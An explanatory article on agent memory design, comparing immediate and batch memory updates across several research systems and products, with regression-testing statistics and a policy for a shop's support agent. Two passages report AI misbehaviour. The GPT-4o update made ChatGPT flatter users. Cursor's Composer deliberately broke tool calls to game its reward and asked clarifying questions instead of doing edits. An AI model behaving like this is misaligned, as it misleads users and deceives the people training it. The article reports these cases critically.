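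A background process can correct an entry that became wrong because time passed. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. A hot-path update happens only when a conversation triggers it, so the old entry would still be there when the user next asked for a restaurant. A background process can also reconcile conflicting entries, such as OpenAI's example of "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

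The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports results from OpenAI's own tests. ChatGPT's success rate at recalling facts rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. On tests of whether memory was up to date, it rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. These results don't isolate the effect of update timing, because the later systems also draw on far more of the user's history than the 2024 system, which wrote only during conversations. OpenAI also claims to have cut the computing needed to serve dreaming to free users by a factor of about five, but doesn't give the cost per user.

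OpenAI discloses less about each update than Anthropic does, partly because its readers are users and not developers.

| | Anthropic's Dreams | Dreaming in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| What the job reads | One store and up to 100 chosen sessions | Past chats, and sometimes files and connected apps |
| When it runs | When a developer starts or schedules it | In the background, at an undisclosed interval |
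| What a person can inspect | The whole new store and a transcript of the job | A summary that may omit details |
| Way back | The unmodified original | A return to the older saved memories |
| Test of each new memory on tasks | None described | None described |

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that users can correct the summary and see some of the sources behind a reply. It mentions a version history for saved memories but not for the memory that dreaming writes. A user who prefers last month's version has no documented way to restore it and can only correct individual points.

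### How large a drop can 100 tasks reveal?

A reviewer can spot an obvious falsehood, but an entry that looks sensible may still make the agent worse. For this reason, *SkillOpt* (2026) scores every proposed edit on held-out tasks and accepts only those that beat the current score. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) runs the old and new versions on the same held-out tasks. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) accepts a change only if it repairs the task that prompted it and passes a regression test that includes tasks the agent already solves.

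Suppose the support agent has a known success rate of 70%, and the shop tries a new memory on 100 held-out tasks that are a random sample of its work. If the new memory is exactly as good as the old one, the number of successes has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 4.6$$

The shop wants to block no more than 2.5% of harmless updates. A memory as good as the current one gets 61 or fewer successes 3.4% of the time and 60 or fewer 2.1% of the time, so the gate can block an update only at 60 or fewer successes. The shop therefore can't tell a measured drop of less than 10 points from chance.

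| True drop in success rate | Extra failures a day | Chance that the gate blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4 | 6% |
| 5 points | 10 | 17% |
| 10 points | 20 | 54% |
| 15 points | 30 | 87% |

The check misses most small regressions. The shop would need about 680 tasks to catch a 5-point drop 80% of the time, and about 4,200 to catch a 2-point drop as reliably. If the 70% baseline came from just 100 other tasks, it would be uncertain too, and the measured drop would have to be about 13 points to stand out from chance.

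Running both memories on the same tasks lets the shop ignore every task where the result didn't change. If the update is harmless, each changed result is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so six losses and no gains would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) uses the same threshold of six changes in one direction. With its 60 tasks, a true change in 5% of tasks would be detected only 7.9% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take 157 tasks. With the shop's 100 tasks, the chance of detecting it is 38%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that pairing was typically about twice as efficient as comparing separate averages, based on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard.

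This advantage shrinks when an update helps some tasks and harms others. If the new memory fixes five tasks, the paired test can detect a drop only if it also breaks at least 15. An update that truly breaks 10% of tasks and fixes 5% would pass the test about five times in six. *The Regression Tax* (2026), which compares agents with and without libraries of stored skills, therefore counts gains and regressions separately, in addition to the net result.

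The shop can find some regressions by checking each kind of task separately. Refunds make up a tenth of its work, so a random set of 100 tasks has about 10 of them. If the agent used to handle all 10 correctly and the new memory breaks half, overall success drops by only 5 points, which the gate will probably miss, but five new failures in 10 refund tasks would be hard to overlook.

Held-out tasks also go out of date. If their answers are still based on a 30-day limit, the gate will mark the correct 14-day lesson as a mistake and may block it, so staff have to update the tasks when the rules change.

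### Who has to prove what?

The calculation assumes that an update passes unless it is clearly worse. *SkillOpt* instead accepts an update only if it scores higher. If the current score is 70, a memory that is truly 5 points worse would reach 71 or more only 12% of the time, while one that is 5 points better would do so 85% of the time. This rule is much better at blocking harmful updates, but it also rejects more than half of the updates that make no difference to the score. Some of those could still be useful, such as a correction for a rare order format that doesn't appear in the test.

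*AgentAssay* (2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for a test that finds no regression but had too few tasks to detect one. With 100 tasks and a concern about 5-point drops, the shop would often get this result. It could then run more tasks, or run each task several times to reduce random variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends repeated runs.

Small losses can add up if the shop compares each release only with the one before. Five releases that each lower success by 2 points have roughly a three-in-four chance of all passing, and together they lower the agent's success rate from 70% to 60%. *MemSkill* (2026) avoids this by comparing each new version with the best one so far and reverting to it if the new one does worse. But the best score is partly luck. If ten equally good versions with a true success rate of 70% each ran on a fresh sample of 100 tasks,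 the highest score would average about 77%. The shop should retest the apparent winner on new tasks before using it as a standard.

### Releasing a new memory to a few tasks first

Real tasks can reveal problems that the held-out set doesn't cover. In a staged release, the shop would use the new memory for, say, 10% of tasks and compare the results with the rest. If the update made the agent answer every refund request wrongly, it would affect two customers a day instead of 20, and staff might notice within a day or two.

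A staged release is much slower at finding small drops, because 10% of the work is only 20 tasks a day and collecting 100 takes five days. If the new memory contains the correct 14-day limit, the other 18 refund customers a day keep getting the old answer, which makes 90 customers over those five days. The shop could shorten the trial for a correction that staff have confirmed and use the full five days for a change to the agent's general procedure.

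If the trial goes badly, the shop can go back to using the old memory store for new tasks. But it then loses the good changes in the batch and anything the agent has written to the new store since. Staff also have to mark the trajectories that the bad memory influenced, as with the store-credit lesson.

### Why a tested batch can still do harm

A nightly batch might contain 30 changes, only one of them harmful. If the gate blocks the batch, the shop can search for the harmful change by testing half the changes at a time, which takes about five rounds, or 500 test runs. This works for a large drop. For a 5-point drop, the result of each round is likely to be misleading. And if two changes do harm only in combination, the problem disappears when they are split up, and the search identifies neither. *MemSkill* caps the number of changes in each round of updates, which makes a search like this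 easier.

Large rewrites can also remove useful detail, as in the experiments where repeated merging made specific lessons vague. Paraphrasing can easily damage an exact instruction. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user complained that the new summary disrupted explicit memories they had been using to configure the chatbot, though one complaint doesn't show how common the problem is. Dreams lets developers specify content that must stay the same.

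A batch also puts all its errors into use at once. A bad immediate write to a shared store can affect every later task too, but it is a single entry, so the shop has a good chance of tracing the first failures to it. Tracing failures is harder after an overnight batch, which may have changed how the agent handles every kind of task.

A batch can pass every test and still fail if the tests miss the same problems that the feedback misses. The best-documented example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update changed the model's weights, not a memory store, but it resembles a batch memory update because OpenAI combined several changes, tested them together and released them on a schedule.

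An update to GPT‑4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

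OpenAI's gate included offline tests, which generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch because the other results were good. More trial users probably wouldn't have helped, because users share a liking for flattery and a larger sample wouldn't remove it.

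The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring an old memory store only changes text, as the prompt edit did, so once someone notices the problem, it should be faster than replacing a model.

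Noticing the problem is harder, especially if the gate relies on the same customer ratings that led the agent to give unjustified refunds. OpenAI responded to its failure by adding tests for sycophancy and agreeing to block launches over concerns from expert testers, even when user trials look good. The shop could similarly have staff audit a sample of refunds against the policy, and block a release if the audit goes poorly, even if customers like the new version.

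## How can immediate and batch updates be combined?

A gate protects the agent from a bad batch, but the agent still needs a way to correct itself before the next batch is ready. In several research systems, the agent therefore writes to memory as soon as a task ends, and a slower process later merges or corrects what it wrote.

Designers of systems that combine the two often cite complementary learning systems theory, a 1995 account of human memory by James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly. Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland updated it in 2016 with artificial agents in mind. In this theory, the hippocampus records individual episodes quickly, while the neocortex slowly extracts what many episodes have in common. According to the theory, the brain needs both because a single network that learned everything quickly would be prone to catastrophic forgetting.

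For language agents, the theory is a design analogy, not evidence. Text entries don't share connections, so adding a refund rule doesn't change the stored text of the lost-parcel rule. *Auto-Dreamer* uses the theory as a design principle and makes no biological claim about language models. The theory also doesn't determine when the slow step should run. The papers on three of the systems below cite it, but each system starts that step differently.

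### Auto-Dreamer, step by step

Auto-Dreamer, released in May 2026, follows the analogy closely. When a session ends, a language model reads the trajectory and appends short entries to the memory bank. Each entry is a fact or a procedure, with a link to the trajectory it came from. This model never searches the bank or changes older entries, so it can't damage them, but it also can't detect when a new entry repeats or contradicts an older one. The agent can retrieve the new entries in its next task.

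After every $k$ sessions, a second model (the consolidator) replaces the recently written and recently retrieved entries with a new set, $\mathcal{S}$. It can search the bank and open the trajectories the entries came from. Each new entry must cite its sources.

The consolidator writes new entries instead of editing old ones in place. An old entry's content drops out of use unless the consolidator writes it again.

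The researchers trained the consolidator by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever earns a high score. For each region it wrote eight alternative replacement sets. An agent with fixed weights then attempted test tasks with each set as its only memory. The reward for a set was

$$r = U(\mathcal{S}) + \alpha\left(U(\mathcal{S}) - \mathbb{E}[U(\tilde{\mathcal{S}})]\right)$$

Here $U(\mathcal{S})$ is the agent's average score with the set, $\tilde{\mathcal{S}}$ is the same set with some entries hidden at random, and $\alpha$ is a weight. The part in brackets measures how much the entries matter. Suppose one set contains the 14-day refund limit twice, a second contains the limit and the procedure for photographing damage, and the agent scores 0.80 with either. Hiding one copy of the limit doesn't change the score, so the first set's reward stays at 0.80. If hiding one entry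 in the second set lowers the score to 0.60, its reward with $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0.90. If hiding entries raises the score, some of them are harmful, and the reward falls.

In the main test, the agent started with an empty memory and worked through a stream of tasks. The table shows success rates, with the final memory size in tokens in brackets. UMEM is a competing method that uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes memories during the stream.

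| System | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.7% | 30.8% | 44.6% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 30.2% (3,877) | 32.8% (16,846) | 52.0% (890) |
| ReasoningBank | 30.9% (155,117) | 31.1% (42,784) | 49.8% (24,362) |
| UMEM | 34.1% (80,918) | 58.4% (62,947) | not tested |
| Auto-Dreamer, untrained | 31.4% (5,700) | 59.2% (6,900) | 46.6% (1,067) |
| Auto-Dreamer | 41.1% (6,947) | 60.2% (10,954) | 52.3% (927) |

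The ScienceWorld result is the most impressive, with a seven-point lead over UMEM and a memory about a twelfth of the size. But the consolidator was trained on other ScienceWorld tasks. On ALFWorld, its lead over UMEM is about five tasks out of 274, and on WebArena its lead over Agent Workflow Memory is less than one task out of 117. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs. The agent also retrieved only three entries at the start of each task, which the paper acknowledges favours small memories. None of the methods it was compared with simply retrieved past trajectories, which did better than rewritten lessons in several of the experiments described earlier.

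The untrained version had the same tools and instructions, so comparing it with the trained one separates the effect of the schedule from the effect of the training. With the writer alone, the ScienceWorld memory grew to 61,679 tokens. The untrained consolidator cut that to 5,700, but the agent's success rate was less than three points above the rate without memory. Training raised the success rate by another 9.7 points. A team that copied the schedule without the training might get a much smaller memory but little improvement in its agent's work. On ALFWorld, however, the untrained version did almost as well as the trained one.

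In another test, each method with a consolidation step rewrote the same memory bank once, and the agent then attempted new tasks. Using the bank rewritten by Auto-Dreamer, the agent succeeded on 72.7% of ALFWorld tasks and 44.3% of ScienceWorld tasks, two to three percentage points above the best competing method on each. This lead was smaller than the one in the stream of tasks, which suggests that some of Auto-Dreamer's advantage there came from limiting the memory's growth.

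### How often should the consolidator run?

On ScienceWorld, the agent did better with an update interval of 10 sessions, the main setting, than with intervals of 1, 5 or 20. On ALFWorld, results differed by only about five points across all the intervals tested, and the agent scored 1.1 points higher with an interval of 5 than with the main setting of 8.

The paper's explanation is that one session gives the consolidator too little to compare, while 20 sessions give it more than it can work through with a limited number of tool calls. The test also doesn't rule out that the consolidator does best on batches like those it was trained on. In the puzzle experiments, batches of 32 worked better than batches of 8 when updates were forced, so the best size depends on the system and the tasks.

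At 200 tasks a day, the support agent would finish 10 tasks every 72 minutes, but only about one of them would be a refund. The shop could consolidate once a night instead of 20 times a day, sorting the day's trajectories by type and processing about 10 of the same type at a time, so that each call to the model compares similar tasks.

### What the rewrite loses

Consolidation hurt one family of ALFWorld tasks, in which the agent must examine an object under a lamp. In one case, the alarm clock was on desk 2 and the lamp on desk 1. The untrained version kept more of these details, and the agent succeeded. The trained version replaced them with general advice on examining objects, and the agent kept returning to the wrong desk. Without this family, the trained version's lead over the untrained one grows from 1.0 to 4.9 points. Since the overall figure is an average over six families, training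 must have lowered success on the lamp tasks from about 51% to 32%.

When entries contradicted each other, the consolidator often dropped them all and wrote a more general rule. In one ScienceWorld task, the writer's entries named both the crocodile and the sea turtle as the longest-lived animal, and the consolidator replaced them with advice to compare the animals on offer. That helped because the agent already knew enough about animals to compare them. But if the same method replaced refund limits of "30 days" and "14 days" with "check the refund limit", the support agent would have nowhere to look it up.

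The consolidator's instructions also suggest settling disagreements by frequency. On the night after a rule change, the bank would contain far more evidence for the old rule than for the new one, so the consolidator could keep the old rule. A later job could recover the right number from the trajectories in the log, but the agent can't read those trajectories while it works.

### Other ways to divide the work

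*All-Mem* preserves details by archiving old text instead of discarding it. Each entry keeps its raw evidence unchanged, along with a summary that the system can rewrite. A periodic offline job splits entries that mix topics, merges duplicates, and marks entries that newer ones have replaced. It makes a change only if the model proposing it reports at least 90% confidence. Ordinary search no longer returns replaced entries, but the new entries link to them. After the refund change, a search would find the 14-day rule, and a link would lead to the 30-day rule for a customer who bought under the old terms.

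In tests on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, hiding old entries from search and keeping them in an archive both helped. All-Mem answered 54.6% of questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.9% when every entry stayed searchable, and to 52.7% when it couldn't follow links back to archived evidence. The offline work used 1,237 tokens per conversational turn, compared with 539 for the immediate write. Looking for problems took about two-thirds of the offline tokens. The 90% threshold relies on the model's own confidence, which may be wrong in the same way as the edit.

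Another design waits until a subject comes up repeatedly before summarizing it. *RecMem* (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) first stores each exchange between user and assistant word for word without calling a language model, and adds a numerical code for search. It writes a summary and a list of facts only when a new exchange closely resembles at least four or five earlier ones. On LoCoMo with GPT-4.1-mini, RecMem answered 81.1% of questions correctly and used 193,000 tokens per conversation to build its memory. The best rival memory system, A-Mem, scored 68.8% and used 1.46 million tokens. Putting the whole conversation in the prompt scored 84.2% but becomes impractical as conversations grow.

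RecMem's score depended heavily on the raw exchanges. It fell to 51.9% without them, but only to 79.9% without the summaries. The first drop is large partly because RecMem keeps anything that never recurred only in the raw store.

Waiting for repetition suits common, low-risk subjects. If one customer a month quotes an old-format order number and no other conversations resemble these, a threshold of five earlier cases delays the lesson until the sixth customer. At £5,000 per mishandled order, the five repeats would cost £25,000 unless the agent used the raw records in the meantime. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may neglect rare but critical events. Repetition is also weak evidence that a lesson is true. The false store-credit lesson would create many similar conversations, which would trigger consolidation.

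Once a summary exists, RecMem immediately merges each similar new exchange into it. The summary of a subject that comes up often, such as refunds, would therefore go back to being rewritten frequently, which did a lot of damage in the puzzle experiments.

*LightMem* (Fang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) updates memory in a scheduled pass instead. The system strips redundant words from a conversation, groups what remains by topic, and stores summaries with timestamps. Later, an offline pass compares each entry with similar entries, and only newer entries can change older ones. Because each entry has its own list of possible updates, many updates can run at once. Fang and colleagues report accuracy up to 7.7% higher than the strongest competing system on LongMemEval, another test of recall from conversations, and up to 38 times fewer tokens used to build the memory. Some of that saving comes from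 shortening the text, not from postponing the updates.

LightMem did much worse in *Auto-Dreamer*'s tests. Its success rates were 31.2% on ALFWorld and 28.1% on ScienceWorld, about the same as with no memory. On WebArena it reached 52.0%, close to the best, but with a memory of 370,874 tokens. The tests used an adapted version of LightMem without its usual topic grouping, and its prompt included instructions to extract personal information about a user, which is of little help in simulated household tasks. On ScienceWorld, Auto-Dreamer scored 13 points higher even though both systems consolidated every 10 sessions, which suggests that the content a system writes to memory can matter far more than the timing.

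| System | Immediate write | What starts the slow step | Old text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dreamer | Short entries from one session | A count of sessions | Out of use, with trajectories in the log |
| All-Mem | Raw evidence, a summary and links | A periodic offline run | In an archive, reachable by links |
| RecMem | The raw exchange | Several similar exchanges | Still searchable |
| LightMem | A summary with a timestamp | A scheduled pass | Changed or deleted |

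Scores from different papers aren't a reliable way to rank these systems. A-Mem scored 40.7% on LoCoMo in All-Mem's tests and 60.8% in RecMem's, although both used GPT-4o-mini. LoCoMo and LongMemEval test recall of conversations, so they don't show whether an agent learns to carry out tasks better.

### Pairing text memory with weight updates

Batch updates in a combined system can also change the model's weights. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen et al., 2026) uses failures to write short instructions, called skills, which the agent can use in its next task. Separately, it uses reinforcement learning to adjust a small set of added weights. Training starts only when the system has enough trajectories and the user is away, which it infers from set sleeping hours, 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or a meeting in the user's calendar.

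An immediate update can make the data collected for a later batch update outdated. Suppose the agent overwrites a file without a backup, and a new skill then instructs it to make backups. If training later penalises the model for the original failure, it corrects a problem the skill has already fixed. MetaClaw therefore labels each trajectory with the version of the skill library in use at the time, and discards outdated trajectories before training.

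This can leave the slow half without data. According to the paper's pseudocode, each change to the skills removes all trajectories from earlier versions. If the support agent fails 60 of its 200 daily tasks and writes a skill after each failure, it collects only two or three successful trajectories between changes. Elsewhere, the paper describes training on trajectories from several versions, so the rule is unclear. Releasing new skills in groups would avoid the problem but would delay corrections.

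Xia and colleagues tested the system on 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays. The table shows results for Kimi-K2.5, the only model they tested the full system on. "Files" is the share of file-editing tasks that passed every automatic check.

| Version | First 30 days: all questions | First 30 days: files | Other 14 days: all questions | Other 14 days: files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
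| Skills only | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Skills and weight updates | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

In one example, a skill gave Kimi-K2.5 the right date format for a log entry, but the model still left out a required field. After the weight updates, it included every field. A written skill may be enough when the agent lacks a fact, while training may help more when the agent has the instructions but doesn't follow them reliably.

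Training was slow to take effect. In the 14-day simulation, the full system passed about 9% of file checks in the first four days, and more than half only from day 9. The experiment also didn't test weight updates without skills, so it can't confirm the paper's claim that the two reinforce each other. The procedure doesn't test the new weights before release, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell slightly after training.

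Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates weights from live use on a much larger scale. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A newer Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor's Composer model carries out longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and runs the new version through a set of tests. If there are no significant regressions, Cursor releases it. In a comparison run on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer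 dissatisfied replies. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

Short cycles keep the training data close to the current model's behaviour, but large batches are still needed because the feedback is noisy. The model can also still learn bad behaviour. Composer learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the system discarded those examples instead of penalising them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, which Jackson and colleagues found by monitoring how often it edited code. They then changed the reward.

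The support agent handles too few tasks to copy this approach on its own. At 200 tasks a day, it would take about 5,500 years to match one day of Tab's requests. Weight updates are also harder to undo than text edits, because restoring the previous weights would remove everything else the model had learned since. Letta adds that a developer can move text memories to a new model, but what an agent learns in its weights stays with the old one.

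### A policy for the support agent

The shop can combine these ideas without training a model. The policy below is inferred from the evidence and the earlier cost examples, and nobody has tested it as a complete system.

| Material | When tasks can use it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Not in ordinary searches | The shop's data-retention rule |
| Rule change that staff have confirmed | Immediately | Staff, who can restore the old rule |
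| Lesson inferred from a few tasks | Immediately, with a provisional label | Software, at the expiry time |
| Lesson that has passed the nightly gate | After release | Staff or a later batch |

The agent's software should save each trajectory immediately after the task, along with the memory entries the agent read. Saving it requires no model call, and the record can't mislead tasks that don't read it. There is almost no reason to wait, because unsaved evidence may be impossible to recover. If a customer later reopens a support ticket, for example, the software should add the new outcome to the original record.

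Suppose the payments system rejects a refund at 9:10, and the manager responsible for refunds confirms at 10:00 that the limit is now 14 days. The shop should release that rule at once, because the person who sets it has confirmed it and the evidence is no longer just one noisy result. On average, waiting for a nightly job and an eight-hour approval would lead to 16.7 wrong answers, costing about £83 at £5 each, while waiting 50 minutes for the manager's reply would lead to fewer than one.

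The new rule should replace the old one in a single operation and include the date it takes effect. The 30-day rule should go into an archive so staff can restore it if the manager made a mistake. Only staff should be able to confirm a rule.

If nobody replies, the agent has only an inference. As before, assume it is 80% likely to be right, a right lesson is worth £100 a day, and a wrong one costs £100 a day. With a nightly job and an eight-hour approval, the reviewed lesson would arrive 20 hours later on average and 32 hours later at most. A provisional lesson that expires after 32 hours therefore covers the whole wait. Its expected benefit is

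$$0.8 \times £100 \times \frac{20}{24} \approx £67$$

Even if a wrong lesson stays in use until it expires, the expected harm is only

$$0.2 \times £100 \times \frac{32}{24} \approx £27$$

Writing the lesson at once is worthwhile unless a wrong one would cost more than about £250 a day. Lessons that could cost more than that, or do harm that the shop can't reverse, should wait for staff. Software should enforce the expiry time, because the agent may never see evidence that the lesson is wrong.

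Careful wording can reduce the harm further. "Refuse refunds after 14 days" would turn away customers with valid claims if the limit were still 30 days. "Submit the refund before promising it" is safe under either rule, adds at most one tool call, and keeps producing evidence about which rule applies. Similarly, "Try the debit card first, and offer store credit only if the refund fails" would let the agent find out when the payments system had recovered.

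That night, the batch job should compare the provisional lesson with the day's refunds. Suppose six of the 20 claims were more than 14 days old, and the payments system rejected exactly those six. If a fault had caused six rejections at random, the chance that it would pick out those six claims is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{20}{6}} = \frac{1}{38{,}760}$$

This is strong evidence that a time limit exists, but it doesn't show exactly what the limit is. If the oldest accepted claim was 12 days old and the youngest rejected one was 16, the limit could be anywhere from 12 to 15 days. The job should save that range and ask staff for the exact limit.

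For other lessons, the job should give little weight to trajectories in which the agent was already following the lesson, since they may support it only because the agent followed it. Where possible, the job should add or delete whole entries instead of rewriting them. The new memory then has to pass the gate, including a separate set of refund tests, before tasks can use it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the lesson can stay provisional for one more night, but not indefinitely, because it would then become permanent without ever passing the gate.

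A shop with only one refund a day would need a different trigger, because a nightly job would have nothing to compare. It might wait for 10 refund trajectories or one week, whichever comes first. A provisional lesson would then have to last longer and could do more harm, so asking staff would be more worthwhile.

The shop should keep the evidence after it promotes a lesson. If the lesson later proves wrong, staff can follow its links to the original trajectories, withdraw other lessons that came from them, and recover details that the batch job left out. But keeping customers' conversations forever would create a privacy problem, which *All-Mem* acknowledges about its own archive. For refunds, the shop could delete names and messages after a set period and keep only the delivery date, the claim date and the payments system's response.
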